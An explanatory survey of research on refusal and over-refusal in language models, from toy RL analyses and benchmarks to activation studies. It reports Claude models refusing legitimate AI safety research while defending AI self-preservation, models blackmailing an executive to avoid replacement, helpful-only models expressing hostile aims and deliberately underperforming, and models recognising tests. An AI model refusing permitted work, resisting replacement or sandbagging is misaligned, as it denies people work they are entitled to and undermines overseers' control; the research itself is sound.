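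Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, reach a less comfortable result for a much simpler learner. They were training agents to use what they had found out about their surroundings, and they worried that a lopsided set of tasks would teach an agent to favour one action regardless. An appendix analyses the smallest problem in which this could occur. There are two contexts and two actions. In the first context action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4, and in the second context the rewards are swapped. The agent sees the two rewards, z₁ and z₂, and chooses at random according to

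log-odds of action 1 = (u₁z₁ − u₂z₂) + b

The part in brackets changes with the context, while b is a preference that is the same in both contexts. All three numbers start at zero, and training with REINFORCE adjusts them.

If the two contexts are equally common, b stays at zero and the agent learns to choose correctly in each. If one is more common, b moves towards the action that suits it. According to the paper's equations, with a 50:50 split, the log-odds of the right action initially rise at a rate of 0.001 in both contexts. With an 80:20 split, they initially rise at 0.076 in the common context and fall at 0.074 in the rare one, so the agent learns "take action 1" about 75 times faster than it learns to tell the contexts apart.

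Whether the agent recovers depends on how its parameters are limited. If they can grow freely, it eventually chooses correctly in both contexts, but with an 80:20 mix it was still choosing wrongly in the rare context after 800,000 simulated updates. Chen and colleagues then added weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters back towards zero, to represent the limited capacity of a real network. With the penalty they chose, the final policy strongly favoured the same action in both contexts whenever the more common context made up 70 per cent or more of training. When each context made up 40 to 60 per cent, the policy chose actions according to the context and performed almost equally well whatever the later mix.

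A 70:30 split was enough to make the simple agent fail, while a language model handled 90:10. The most likely reason is that the language model could tell its cases apart more easily. The agent's two contexts differ only in a swap of 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the wording of an arithmetic problem makes its type obvious. So the 70 per cent limit is specific to Chen and colleagues' example and can't be used as a rule for training chatbots. Imbalance should do the most damage when the cases are hard to tell apart and a single habit for all of them is quick to learn. That may well be true of a burglar's and an office worker's questions about the same filing cabinet.

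### Was the failure built in?

An obvious objection to the Alice and Bob experiment is that the researchers created the failure themselves. They wrote 375 transcripts in which Alice refuses questions labelled B, so we should expect a model that has become Alice to refuse them.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is artificial, as did an earlier version of the work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. They defend it as an existence proof, since one example is enough to refute the assumption that a model that improves on its training tasks cannot get worse at other tasks requiring the same skills. They also offer the models for testing methods of predicting or detecting such failures.

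The complaint is right about the refusals but not about the whole result. Before RL, the model still answered 40 per cent of the questions labelled B correctly, and rewarding it for good answers under label A eliminated that accuracy. Barzdukas and colleagues contrast this with Sleeper Agents, an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning taught a model to behave badly when it saw a trigger phrase, and the behaviour survived later training that never used the phrase. In the experiment with labels, RL itself made the model worse, and the label used in training determined which questions it got worse at. Still, the fine-tuning data encouraged this, because they paired both names equally with both labels and gave the model no reason to choose its name by label.

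The existence proof does not show whether ordinary models contain mixtures that RL could select from in this way, but there is some reason to think they do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that RL mainly makes a model's existing successful behaviours more likely. In support, it notes that models without RL often catch up with RL-trained ones when both get many attempts at a problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly treats RL as redistributing probability among responses the model could already give, because training usually penalises drifting from the starting model.

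Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Echo Chamber*. They trained small models from scratch on several collections of worked maths solutions, each in its own format, either a style of computer code or ordinary prose. They didn't name the formats or tell the models to alternate between them. Even so, RL on school maths problems made the models use mostly one format, often within a single pass through the problems.

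RL usually settled on the most accurate format, as the concentration result would suggest, but not always. One model began with 62 per cent of its solutions in one code format and 28 per cent in another, and RL moved it to the rarer one. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the more common format in the original training data. The new model started from a similar split, and the rarer format was still more accurate, yet RL moved the model to the more common one and it ended up with a lower score. The proof assumes that policies stay fixed while their weights change, but in a real network the policies change too, so the one with the best reward at the start won't necessarily become dominant.

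These formats are different ways of solving the same problems, though, and none of them involves behaving well on one kind of task and badly on another. *Echo Chamber* therefore supports the selection step but does not show that natural mixtures contain policies like Alice. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* is relevant to that question because it describes how a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase in ordinary training data can lead a model to learn unintended conditional behaviour.

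The models are useful test beds because researchers know what each policy does and can check predictions against it. However, a method for detecting hidden policies would easily detect Alice, because her name appears in every response. The version with reasoning languages is a fairer test, and one without names, labels or short multiple-choice answers would be fairer still. Barzdukas and colleagues changed these features separately but found it difficult to change them all at once.

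## Refusal in chat and the harmless requests it catches

In the Alice and Bob experiment, a label indicated when the models should refuse. A chat model receives only the request, so it has to learn from examples and scores which requests its developers want it to decline.

In the fine-tuning data, ordinary prompts with helpful answers far outnumber harmful ones with refusals. Xue and colleagues, for instance, followed earlier work and took their harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection, using about 22,000 everyday instructions. A round of RL usually follows. Most commonly, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction becomes the score. Some developers also score safety with explicit rules. Xue and colleagues tried a rule that checks only whether a response is harmful, so any refusal passes.

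### Wording as the trigger

To find out what triggers refusal, Xue and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful part from harmful training requests. This turned the burglar's question about the filing cabinet into the office worker's. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version in three steps, moving further from the original each time. By the last step, the filing-cabinet question had become a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

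The researchers gave these requests to a Llama 3 model that initially refused almost nothing. Before safety training, it refused 4 per cent of the harmless versions. After fine-tuning with four fifths of the weight on harmless prompts, it refused 71 per cent of those versions, and 71, 64 and 45 per cent of the successive rewrites. The decline suggests that the model was reacting to wording shared with the harmful training prompts. But the trigger was broad, since the model still refused nearly half of even the vaguest rewrites.

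The opening of an answer also affects refusals. *Refuse without Refusal*, which traced false refusals partly to stock refusal phrases, found that formulaic openings make a model more sensitive to superficial cues even when they contain no refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a related effect in Olmo-3-7B, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no chat training. When its answer opened with "I'm sorry", the model refused both unsafe requests and safe ones, which can include a request to stop a Python process (a running program). The link between an apology and a refusal therefore doesn't come from safety training alone.

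### Counting needless refusals

The question about killing a Python process comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The Python question, for example, is paired with one about how to kill a person. The safe prompts fall into ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and questions about fictional characters.

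Meta's Llama 2 70B, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22 per cent. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 per cent. GPT-4 fully refused only 6 per cent, most of them questions about the private details of fictional characters. A Mistral model with no safeguards refused almost nothing, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts, so the test needs both safe and unsafe prompts.

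Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Simple confusion over words doesn't quite explain Llama 2's worst result, though. It fully refused 24 out of 25 prompts that named a safe setting, such as a video game, even though it mostly recognised the setting.

These prompts soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. One model produced harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, plus a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts as a check.

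Among 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so models that were safer generally also refused more harmless requests. Some later versions refused fewer prompts of both kinds. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing 57 per cent of the hard set of harmless prompts to 13 per cent, but its last version also refused only 62 per cent of the harmful prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44 per cent of the hard set, down from 91 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.

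These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of ordinary prompts produce very few refusals, so they had to create difficult ones. Developers give far lower figures in system cards, their own reports on their models. In Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of benign requests and Opus 4 refused 0.05 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, refused 0.23 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, according to the commentary *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*. Opus 4.5's extra refusals were mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The same commentary puts Opus 4.1 at 0.13 per cent, so figures from different cards may not be strictly comparable.

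In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 continued to help with benign security tasks and with dual-use ones, which could serve a defender or an attacker.

A model can have a low over-refusal rate overall and still often refuse benign prompts that look harmful. Suppose one benign test prompt in a thousand looks harmful and the model refuses half of those. Its over-refusal rate is then 0.05 per cent, the same as that of Opus 4. But a security professional whose benign questions all look harmful would be refused half the time.

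### Recognising harm and refusing

Llama 2's refusals about video games suggest that a model can detect that a request is harmless and still decline it. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The difference is a direction, a pattern that can be stronger or weaker in the activations. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that the poses could be dangerous.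 The researchers had caused that refusal by adding the direction, so the reason a model gives for refusing isn't reliable evidence of the actual cause.

Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole families of directions that can govern refusal, rather than a single one, according to *Minionese* (2026). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. In Gemma 2 9B, these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. The main difference was the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated needless refusals, but the model still declined 30 to 50 per cent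 of the incomplete or impossible requests.

None of this separates recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by reading the activations of three open models at the last word or word-piece of the user's request, and again at the end of the formatting markers that follow it, just before the model answers. When a model went on to refuse a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point, but those for refused harmful requests at the second.

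A further test supports a causal reading. The researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The right answer was no. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to switch the models' answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. So the refusal direction does not seem to represent the model's judgement of harm.

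If this is right, a model may represent the office worker's question as harmless and still refuse it, because the mention of cabinets and documents triggers refusal independently of the model's estimate of harm. Training could have tied refusal to that estimate instead. Models also accept some harmful requests when their form changes, and Zhao and colleagues found that, at the first point, the representations of accepted harmful requests mostly still resembled those of other harmful requests.

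The results come from models of seven or eight billion parameters and are averages over many prompts, so some individual refusals may still come from a real misjudgement. They also complicate Xue and colleagues' finding that refused harmless queries lie closer to known triggers in the activations than accepted ones do. Xue and colleagues measured this at the final position, where Zhao and colleagues find that the model represents refusal itself, so the queries may be closer partly because the model refuses both them and the triggers. The experiment with the rewritten requests doesn't have this problem.

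### When developers train refusal away

Developers also make "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, partly to test for dangerous abilities that an ordinary model would refuse to show. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study, examined five of them: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx 32B, built on Alibaba's Qwen3; and a version of Qwen3.5 with its refusal direction erased.

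The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful prompts, and Opus 4.5 refused some. Other behaviours shifted as well:

| Change | Models |
|---|---|
| Some broad misconduct or hostile aims | Jinx, Sonnet 4, altered Qwen3.5 |
| Regret after giving a harmful answer | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Support for users' delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, altered Qwen3.5 |
| More deliberate underperformance on arithmetic tests | Opus 4.5 |

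Jinx was the worst, with outputs that sometimes recommended crimes or expressed a wish for world domination, while Sonnet 4's mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for such broad misconduct after narrow training. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. The developers wanted a model that follows instructions, but the result behaves more like a model whose refusal no longer works.

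Nobody outside the companies knows how the Claude versions were trained, so these five cases can't establish the cause. The researchers therefore trained their own, applying fine-tuning and RL to Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, with examples of compliance with harmful prompts and some maths problems. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data instead, they saw no severe misalignment. That control makes it fairly clear that the compliance data caused the spread. (These runs rewarded compliance with harmful prompts generally, not under one condition only.)

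Models can also refuse without being trained to. When the researchers taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths transcripts, some often refused harmful requests. The tendency must have come from the text the models had already learned to continue, much as with Olmo's response to "I'm sorry". Safety training strengthens and redirects a tendency that may already be there.

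The researchers reduced some of the side effects by training models on questions about a constitution, a document they wrote to describe how a helpful-only model should behave and why. The misalignment and the regret decreased, and the models more often obeyed a system prompt that told them to refuse, but they still tended to support delusions. Adding synthetic documents based on the constitution made the helpful-only character more consistent, but also made the models deliberately underperform more often.

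### Harmless look-alikes in training

Remedies for over-refusal either change the training or adjust the activations of a finished model. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods, though effective, give little insight into why models trained with correct labels still refuse harmless queries. One possible reason, suggested by the first section's example, is that correct labels don't help much if the harmless training prompts never look harmful.

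Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing the 22,000 Alpaca instructions with 248 harmless look-alikes made from the harmful training prompts, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the same Llama 3 model.

| Training | Everyday requests refused | School maths refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
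| None | 5 | 0 | 17 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning with Alpaca | 57 | 96 | 100 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning with look-alikes | 21 | 1 | 59 | 8 |
| RL with Alpaca | 7 | 0 | 98 | 8 |
| RL with look-alikes | 4 | 0 | 57 | 25 |

A few hundred well-chosen prompts had more effect than 22,000 ordinary ones, but they had to be close rewrites of the harmful originals. Fine-tuning on vaguer rewrites instead raised refusals of everyday requests from 21 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent.

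But the look-alikes also weakened the intended refusals, especially under RL, where the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse tripled. The model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the figures don't show whether the remaining answers were useful or how dangerous the answers to harmful requests were. Because they trained the same model on each of the two sets, the experiment does show that the choice of harmless prompts affects how far refusal spreads.

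### Written policies and safe completions

Another approach is to tell the model the rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train its o1 and o3 models. A model receives a prompt along with the safety policy for that kind of request and reasons about the policy before answering. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The developers then fine-tune on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the policy out of the prompt, so the trained model has to recall it on its own.

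A written rule can specify which feature matters, while examples alone may leave this unclear. Still, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found o3 brittle. It had learned to comply or refuse based on a prompt's apparent intent, which is often unclear in dual-use fields such as biology.

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the written policies but changed what RL rewards. The new method, safe completion, judges the answer instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

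r = h × s

A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation. Suppose a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, a general answer without dangerous detail has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a full answer has h = 1. If the full answer would be dangerous, its s is 0, so it earns 0, while the bare refusal earns 0.1 and the general answer earns 0.6. If the request is harmless, the full answer earns 1 and the bare refusal still earns 0.1.

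A graded helpfulness score also helps when a model refuses a harmless request in all eight attempts. In the first section, the model learned nothing from this case because every attempt scored the same. With graded scores, a refusal that explains more or offers something useful scores higher, so training can move the model away from bare refusals in small steps.

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Of two models that differed only in safety training, the one trained with safe completion was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its helpfulness was slightly higher on benign prompts and more than a point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scoring, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and gives credit for the alternatives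 that safe completion trains a model to offer.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, provided a more independent check. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. GPT-5 also did better than o3 on both safety and helpfulness, although those models differ in many other ways. Other researchers have adopted the idea, some while keeping refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

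### How much over-refusal to accept

None of these remedies removes the trade-off, but the first section's inequality can help judge it. The deployment mix in that section's example has 5 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes per 1,000 prompts. Based on Xue and colleagues' results for RL, switching from Alpaca to look-alike training would avoid about 41 needless refusals in that mix but let through 0.86 more harmful requests. The switch is worthwhile unless one harmful answer is worse than about 48 needless refusals.

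Needless refusals are probably not worth accepting to prevent advice on shoplifting, but they plainly are to prevent detailed help with a biological weapon, where a developer could reasonably accept thousands to prevent one such answer. So a sensible developer would tolerate far more over-refusal in some fields than in others. The commentary on Opus 4.5 makes a similar case for that model's higher rate: the refusals are confined to sensitive topics, and a user can often talk Claude out of a mistaken one. A mistaken refusal does little harm if the user can reverse it with one more message.

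Safe completions change this trade-off, because a general answer helps the legitimate user more than a refusal does and helps the malicious one less than a full answer would. In a controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, the model trained this way was as safe as the one trained to refuse and about half a point more helpful. GPT-5, the production model trained this way, also made less serious mistakes, with 15 per cent of its unsafe answers carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43 per cent for o3. But some users need exactly the detail that a safe answer leaves out. For people who work on making AI systems safer, such as research engineers testing a model for misconduct, a refusal may be a much bigger setback than having to send one extra message.

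## Refusing to help with AI safety research

AI companies use their own models as research assistants, including for work meant to make later models safer. An assistant that opposed this work could sabotage it quietly, for example by writing poor training data or recommending a weak monitor. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of sabotage on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 ("Opus 4.5 Preview").

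An automatic grader flagged a few possible cases of sabotage, but the ones the researchers read were all false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often openly refused to do safety research.

### A simulated laboratory

In the tests, each model played a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, used inside the company. A second model, the evaluator, simulated the laboratory by writing the user's messages and inventing the output of every tool the tested model called.

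In every task, the tested model had to help improve, change or monitor an AI model, the subject. The researchers varied four things:

- **The purpose of the research.** Some purposes were relevant to safety, such as making the subject less inclined to preserve itself, changing its views on an issue, or stopping it from reporting wrongdoing where there was none. Others were general, such as improving its maths.
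- **The work itself**, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor.
- **The subject's identity**, which was either the tested model itself or a different model.
- **The degree of autonomy.** The tested model either helped a user or worked alone.

Souly and colleagues grouped the combinations into five sets. They show the refusal rates in charts, without exact figures or a total number of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview clearly refused safety-relevant tasks much more often than general ones. Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar refusals.

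The comparison between models isn't quite even. The researchers chose the safety-relevant purposes to provoke unusual behaviour, based on their experience with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 Preview, so those two models faced tasks picked with their quirks in mind. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often either model refuses safety research in general.

A refusal rate also depends on which attempts the researchers count. After a refusal, the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. If a model refused twice and then complied, it refused in two thirds of the attempts, but a count of only final attempts would record no refusal.

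### The reasons the models gave

When asked to help with research tasks such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, so that it won't resist being replaced, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often replied that self-preservation is valid in some circumstances and important to keep. They also defended a model's ability to report wrongdoing when it thinks this is appropriate.

Other refusals concerned who should do the work. When a task was about the tested model itself, the models sometimes said that an AI system should not take part in its own training. They also called some tasks too broad and said that people at Anthropic should approve changes to training data or to models in public use. In some of these cases, they recommended changes but wouldn't make them.

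Opus 4.5 Preview refused somewhat less often when it could reason before answering. In its written reasoning, it sometimes considered refusing, decided that it was overthinking the wider implications, and did the task. The effect varied with the purpose of the research, and for some purposes reasoning increased refusals. Reasoning made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 refused.

When the models worked alone, they had a tool for reporting a task complete, and both often used it without attempting the task. The simulation then sent automatic messages asking them to continue. After two or three of these, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it after all.

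Models refused to help with two tasks in the institute's real work. A researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing the test scenarios, and it refused, saying it did not want to help with research that involved deception or measuring harmful capabilities. Another researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in ordinary use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models and harming the integrity of tests, but complied once the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the file.

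### Misfire or objection

These refusals may be misfires like those in chat, triggered because the requests resemble harmful ones. Someone who studies deception has to write about it, and a project to reduce false reports of wrongdoing can look like an attempt to silence a whistle-blower. Alternatively, the models may object to the research itself because it limits AI systems' autonomy or relates to the models' own training.

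If the refusals are misfires, clearer wording should reduce them, as should adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, which worked for chat models. If a model objects to the research, explaining the task more clearly might only confirm the objection.

The formatting request is the best evidence for a misfire. Reformatting text doesn't limit any AI system's autonomy, but this text was full of alarming words. Some refusals of general research also had nothing to do with AI autonomy. The evaluator had been instructed to look for misconduct and sometimes made a harmless task sound worse. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving advice on learning, which the tested models sometimes refused. Removing those instructions reduced refusals by Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased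 them for Opus 4.5 Preview.

The changes of mind support the same conclusion. The automatic messages only asked the model to continue, so a model that then complied had received no new argument. It probably refused at first as a quick reaction and changed its mind when it reconsidered, although it may also have given in to repeated requests.

The same kind of work could be acceptable to the model for improving maths but not for reducing self-preservation. The safety-relevant purposes both limited AI autonomy and sounded alarming, so this difference could reflect either an objection to those limits or a reaction to how the requests sounded.

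A better test of self-protection is to compare how often a model refuses to help with research on itself and with research on other models. A model protecting itself should refuse more often when the research would change it. Souly and colleagues found no difference in the overall refusal rate. That counts against self-protection, though a model might also refuse to help with research on another model because it sees that model as its replacement, or because it objects on behalf of AI systems in general.

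The models gave their own training as a reason for refusing when they were the subject of the research, but they did not refuse more often overall. They may have refused anyway and given a reason that fit the task. A stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a refusal, as Gemma's refusal about yoga showed.

On balance, a misfire explains more of these results than an objection does, but an objection explains at least as well why Opus 4.5 Preview refused despite the explanatory file. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare tasks that limit AI autonomy but sound bland with tasks that sound alarming but don't affect autonomy. Souly and colleagues designed their scenarios to detect sabotage and did not make this comparison.

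The study also did not trace the refusals to particular training data. Opus 4.1 refused much less often than the two newer Claude models, so something in the newer models' training probably contributed. It could have been examples of refusing harmful requests, material about how an AI system should regard itself, or something else.

Anthropic would want its models to object openly in some cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes tests of how well the model follows its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The tests cover whether the model acts as a "transparent conscientious objector" without undermining legitimate oversight. A model that openly declines and asks for human approval fits that description, and is much easier to deal with than one that pretends to help. But Anthropic treats reluctance to assist with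 legitimate safety research as a fault.

### Fewer refusals in newer models

In April 2026 the institute published a follow-up by Kirk, Souly and colleagues. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to UK AISI's post of the same title, the evaluation used 297 scenarios, and the models had to complete each task without human help. None of the models started to sabotage the research on its own initiative, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview almost never refused to help.

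The institute gives no cause for the change. Anthropic knew about the problem by November 2025, because its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 includes the institute's finding that the preview version often refused. The same card reports somewhat fewer over-refusals in the released version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a lower rate of excessive refusals than in other recent Claude models. Anthropic may have deliberately corrected the problem by training the models on safety research tasks, but the refusals could also have fallen as a by-product of other training.

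Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's improvements on safety and alignment measures both to changes in training and to the better discernment of a more powerful model. A more discerning model might recognise that a project on deception is legitimate, which would reduce misfires. Anthropic offers this explanation for the measures in general and doesn't say how much either factor affected refusals of safety research.

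The follow-up also used more scenarios and ran the models in Claude Code itself, whereas the case study used an imitation, so the rates from the two rounds are not strictly comparable. But Kirk and colleagues single out only two of their four models as having refusal rates near zero. This suggests that the other two refused more often in the same tests, in which case the new set-up can't explain the whole decline.

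### Partly completed work

Anthropic's own test gives a less favourable result. It consists of single requests for help with safety research in a coding setting, each with some background about the user and the project. With reasoning switched on, Mythos Preview refused 18 per cent of the requests, up from 12 per cent for Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's refusals were partial, meaning that the model offered to do the parts it considered safe, so it must have refused fewer than 9 per cent of the requests outright.

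Anthropic's rate may differ from the institute's near-zero rate partly because the two count partial help differently. The institute also tested unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and gave them long assignments, while Anthropic used single messages. A model may react differently to a request it can answer with words than to an assignment it has to carry out.

Kirk and colleagues also report that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task, which a count of refusals misses. Suppose a researcher asks for training examples covering five kinds of self-preservation, and the model writes them for four. Training on those examples could leave the fifth kind untouched. The omission is more dangerous if the model doesn't mention it, because the researcher may not look for it.

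A model that completes only part of a long task may be covertly refusing, but it may also have misunderstood the task, run into technical trouble or stopped too early. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check which parts were missing. It would be evidence of an objection if the missing parts were mostly those that limited AI autonomy, while ordinary mistakes would be more likely if the gaps were spread evenly over safety-relevant and general tasks.

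### Suspicion of being tested

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so Souly and colleagues checked how realistic their simulation was. They collected records of the institute's own work with Claude Code, ran summaries of the same tasks through the simulation, and asked models to tell the real records from the simulated ones. The simulated tools and users looked fairly real, since even the best model, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

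The safety research scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, because they were more sensitive than the institute's everyday coding. Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion of being tested is less of a problem if real tasks of the same kind would also arouse it. That seems right for refusals, because a researcher at Anthropic who really wanted to reduce self-preservation would have to send a similar request, and the model might suspect a test then too.

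Suspicion of being tested doesn't appear to be the main cause of the refusals in the case study. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5 per cent, but both refused often. With reasoning, the figures rose to 17.1 and 36.3 per cent, while Opus 4.5 Preview's refusals fell. (A model that reasons at length also has more opportunities to mention a test, so its suspicion may not have grown as much as the figures did.) The two refusals in the institute's own work are better evidence, since nobody was testing the models at the time.

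In the follow-up, models may have refused less because they recognised the test. UK AISI found that all four models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. Opus 4.7 Preview was notably more likely to raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Anthropic puts the rate of such mentions at 12 per cent for an early version of Mythos Preview, 16 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.6.

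None of this shows that the newer models hid an inclination to refuse. A model that suspected a test might equally refuse more, if it thought the testers were checking whether it would agree to something improper. But the near-zero refusal rate comes from scenarios the models could recognise as tests, and Anthropic's 18 per cent figure is a good reason not to expect the same rate in everyday safety research.

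## Safety training on conversations, tested on agents

The Claude models that declined to help with safety research refused too much. Safety training can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model behaves well in conversation but does harm as an agent. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by sending emails or running code.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this failure in five open models. They wrote 2,304 prompts, grouped in sets that made the same request with and without tools, for jobs such as transferring money or retrieving patient records. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it refused 75 per cent of the harmful requests in chat. The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools,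 so the wording changed along with the setting. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and likewise found that refusing in text doesn't carry over reliably to tool calls.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction in each model's activations, and in four of the five models it was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

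### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which nobody asks the model for anything harmful. The model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. The company's emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will replace the model that afternoon with a system with different goals. They also suggest that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and that his superiors are out of reach. The model can accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

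Anthropic ran the test 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79 per cent, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did. In control runs with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its rate, but only to 37 per cent. Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for cases where a model chooses a harmful action on its own to protect itself or its goal.

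Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so they had identified the harm. But safety training in chat mostly teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests, and this scenario doesn't contain one, so the model has to reject an option it generated itself.

### What went wrong with Claude 4

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's harmlessness training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have encouraged it as a side effect. The third possibility is that the harmlessness training didn't cover situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to continue text of all kinds.

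Kutasov and colleagues think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. The vast majority of the harmlessness data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. If no training prompt puts the model in charge of an email account, training can't directly reward or penalise what it does there. Pretraining text also includes plenty of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

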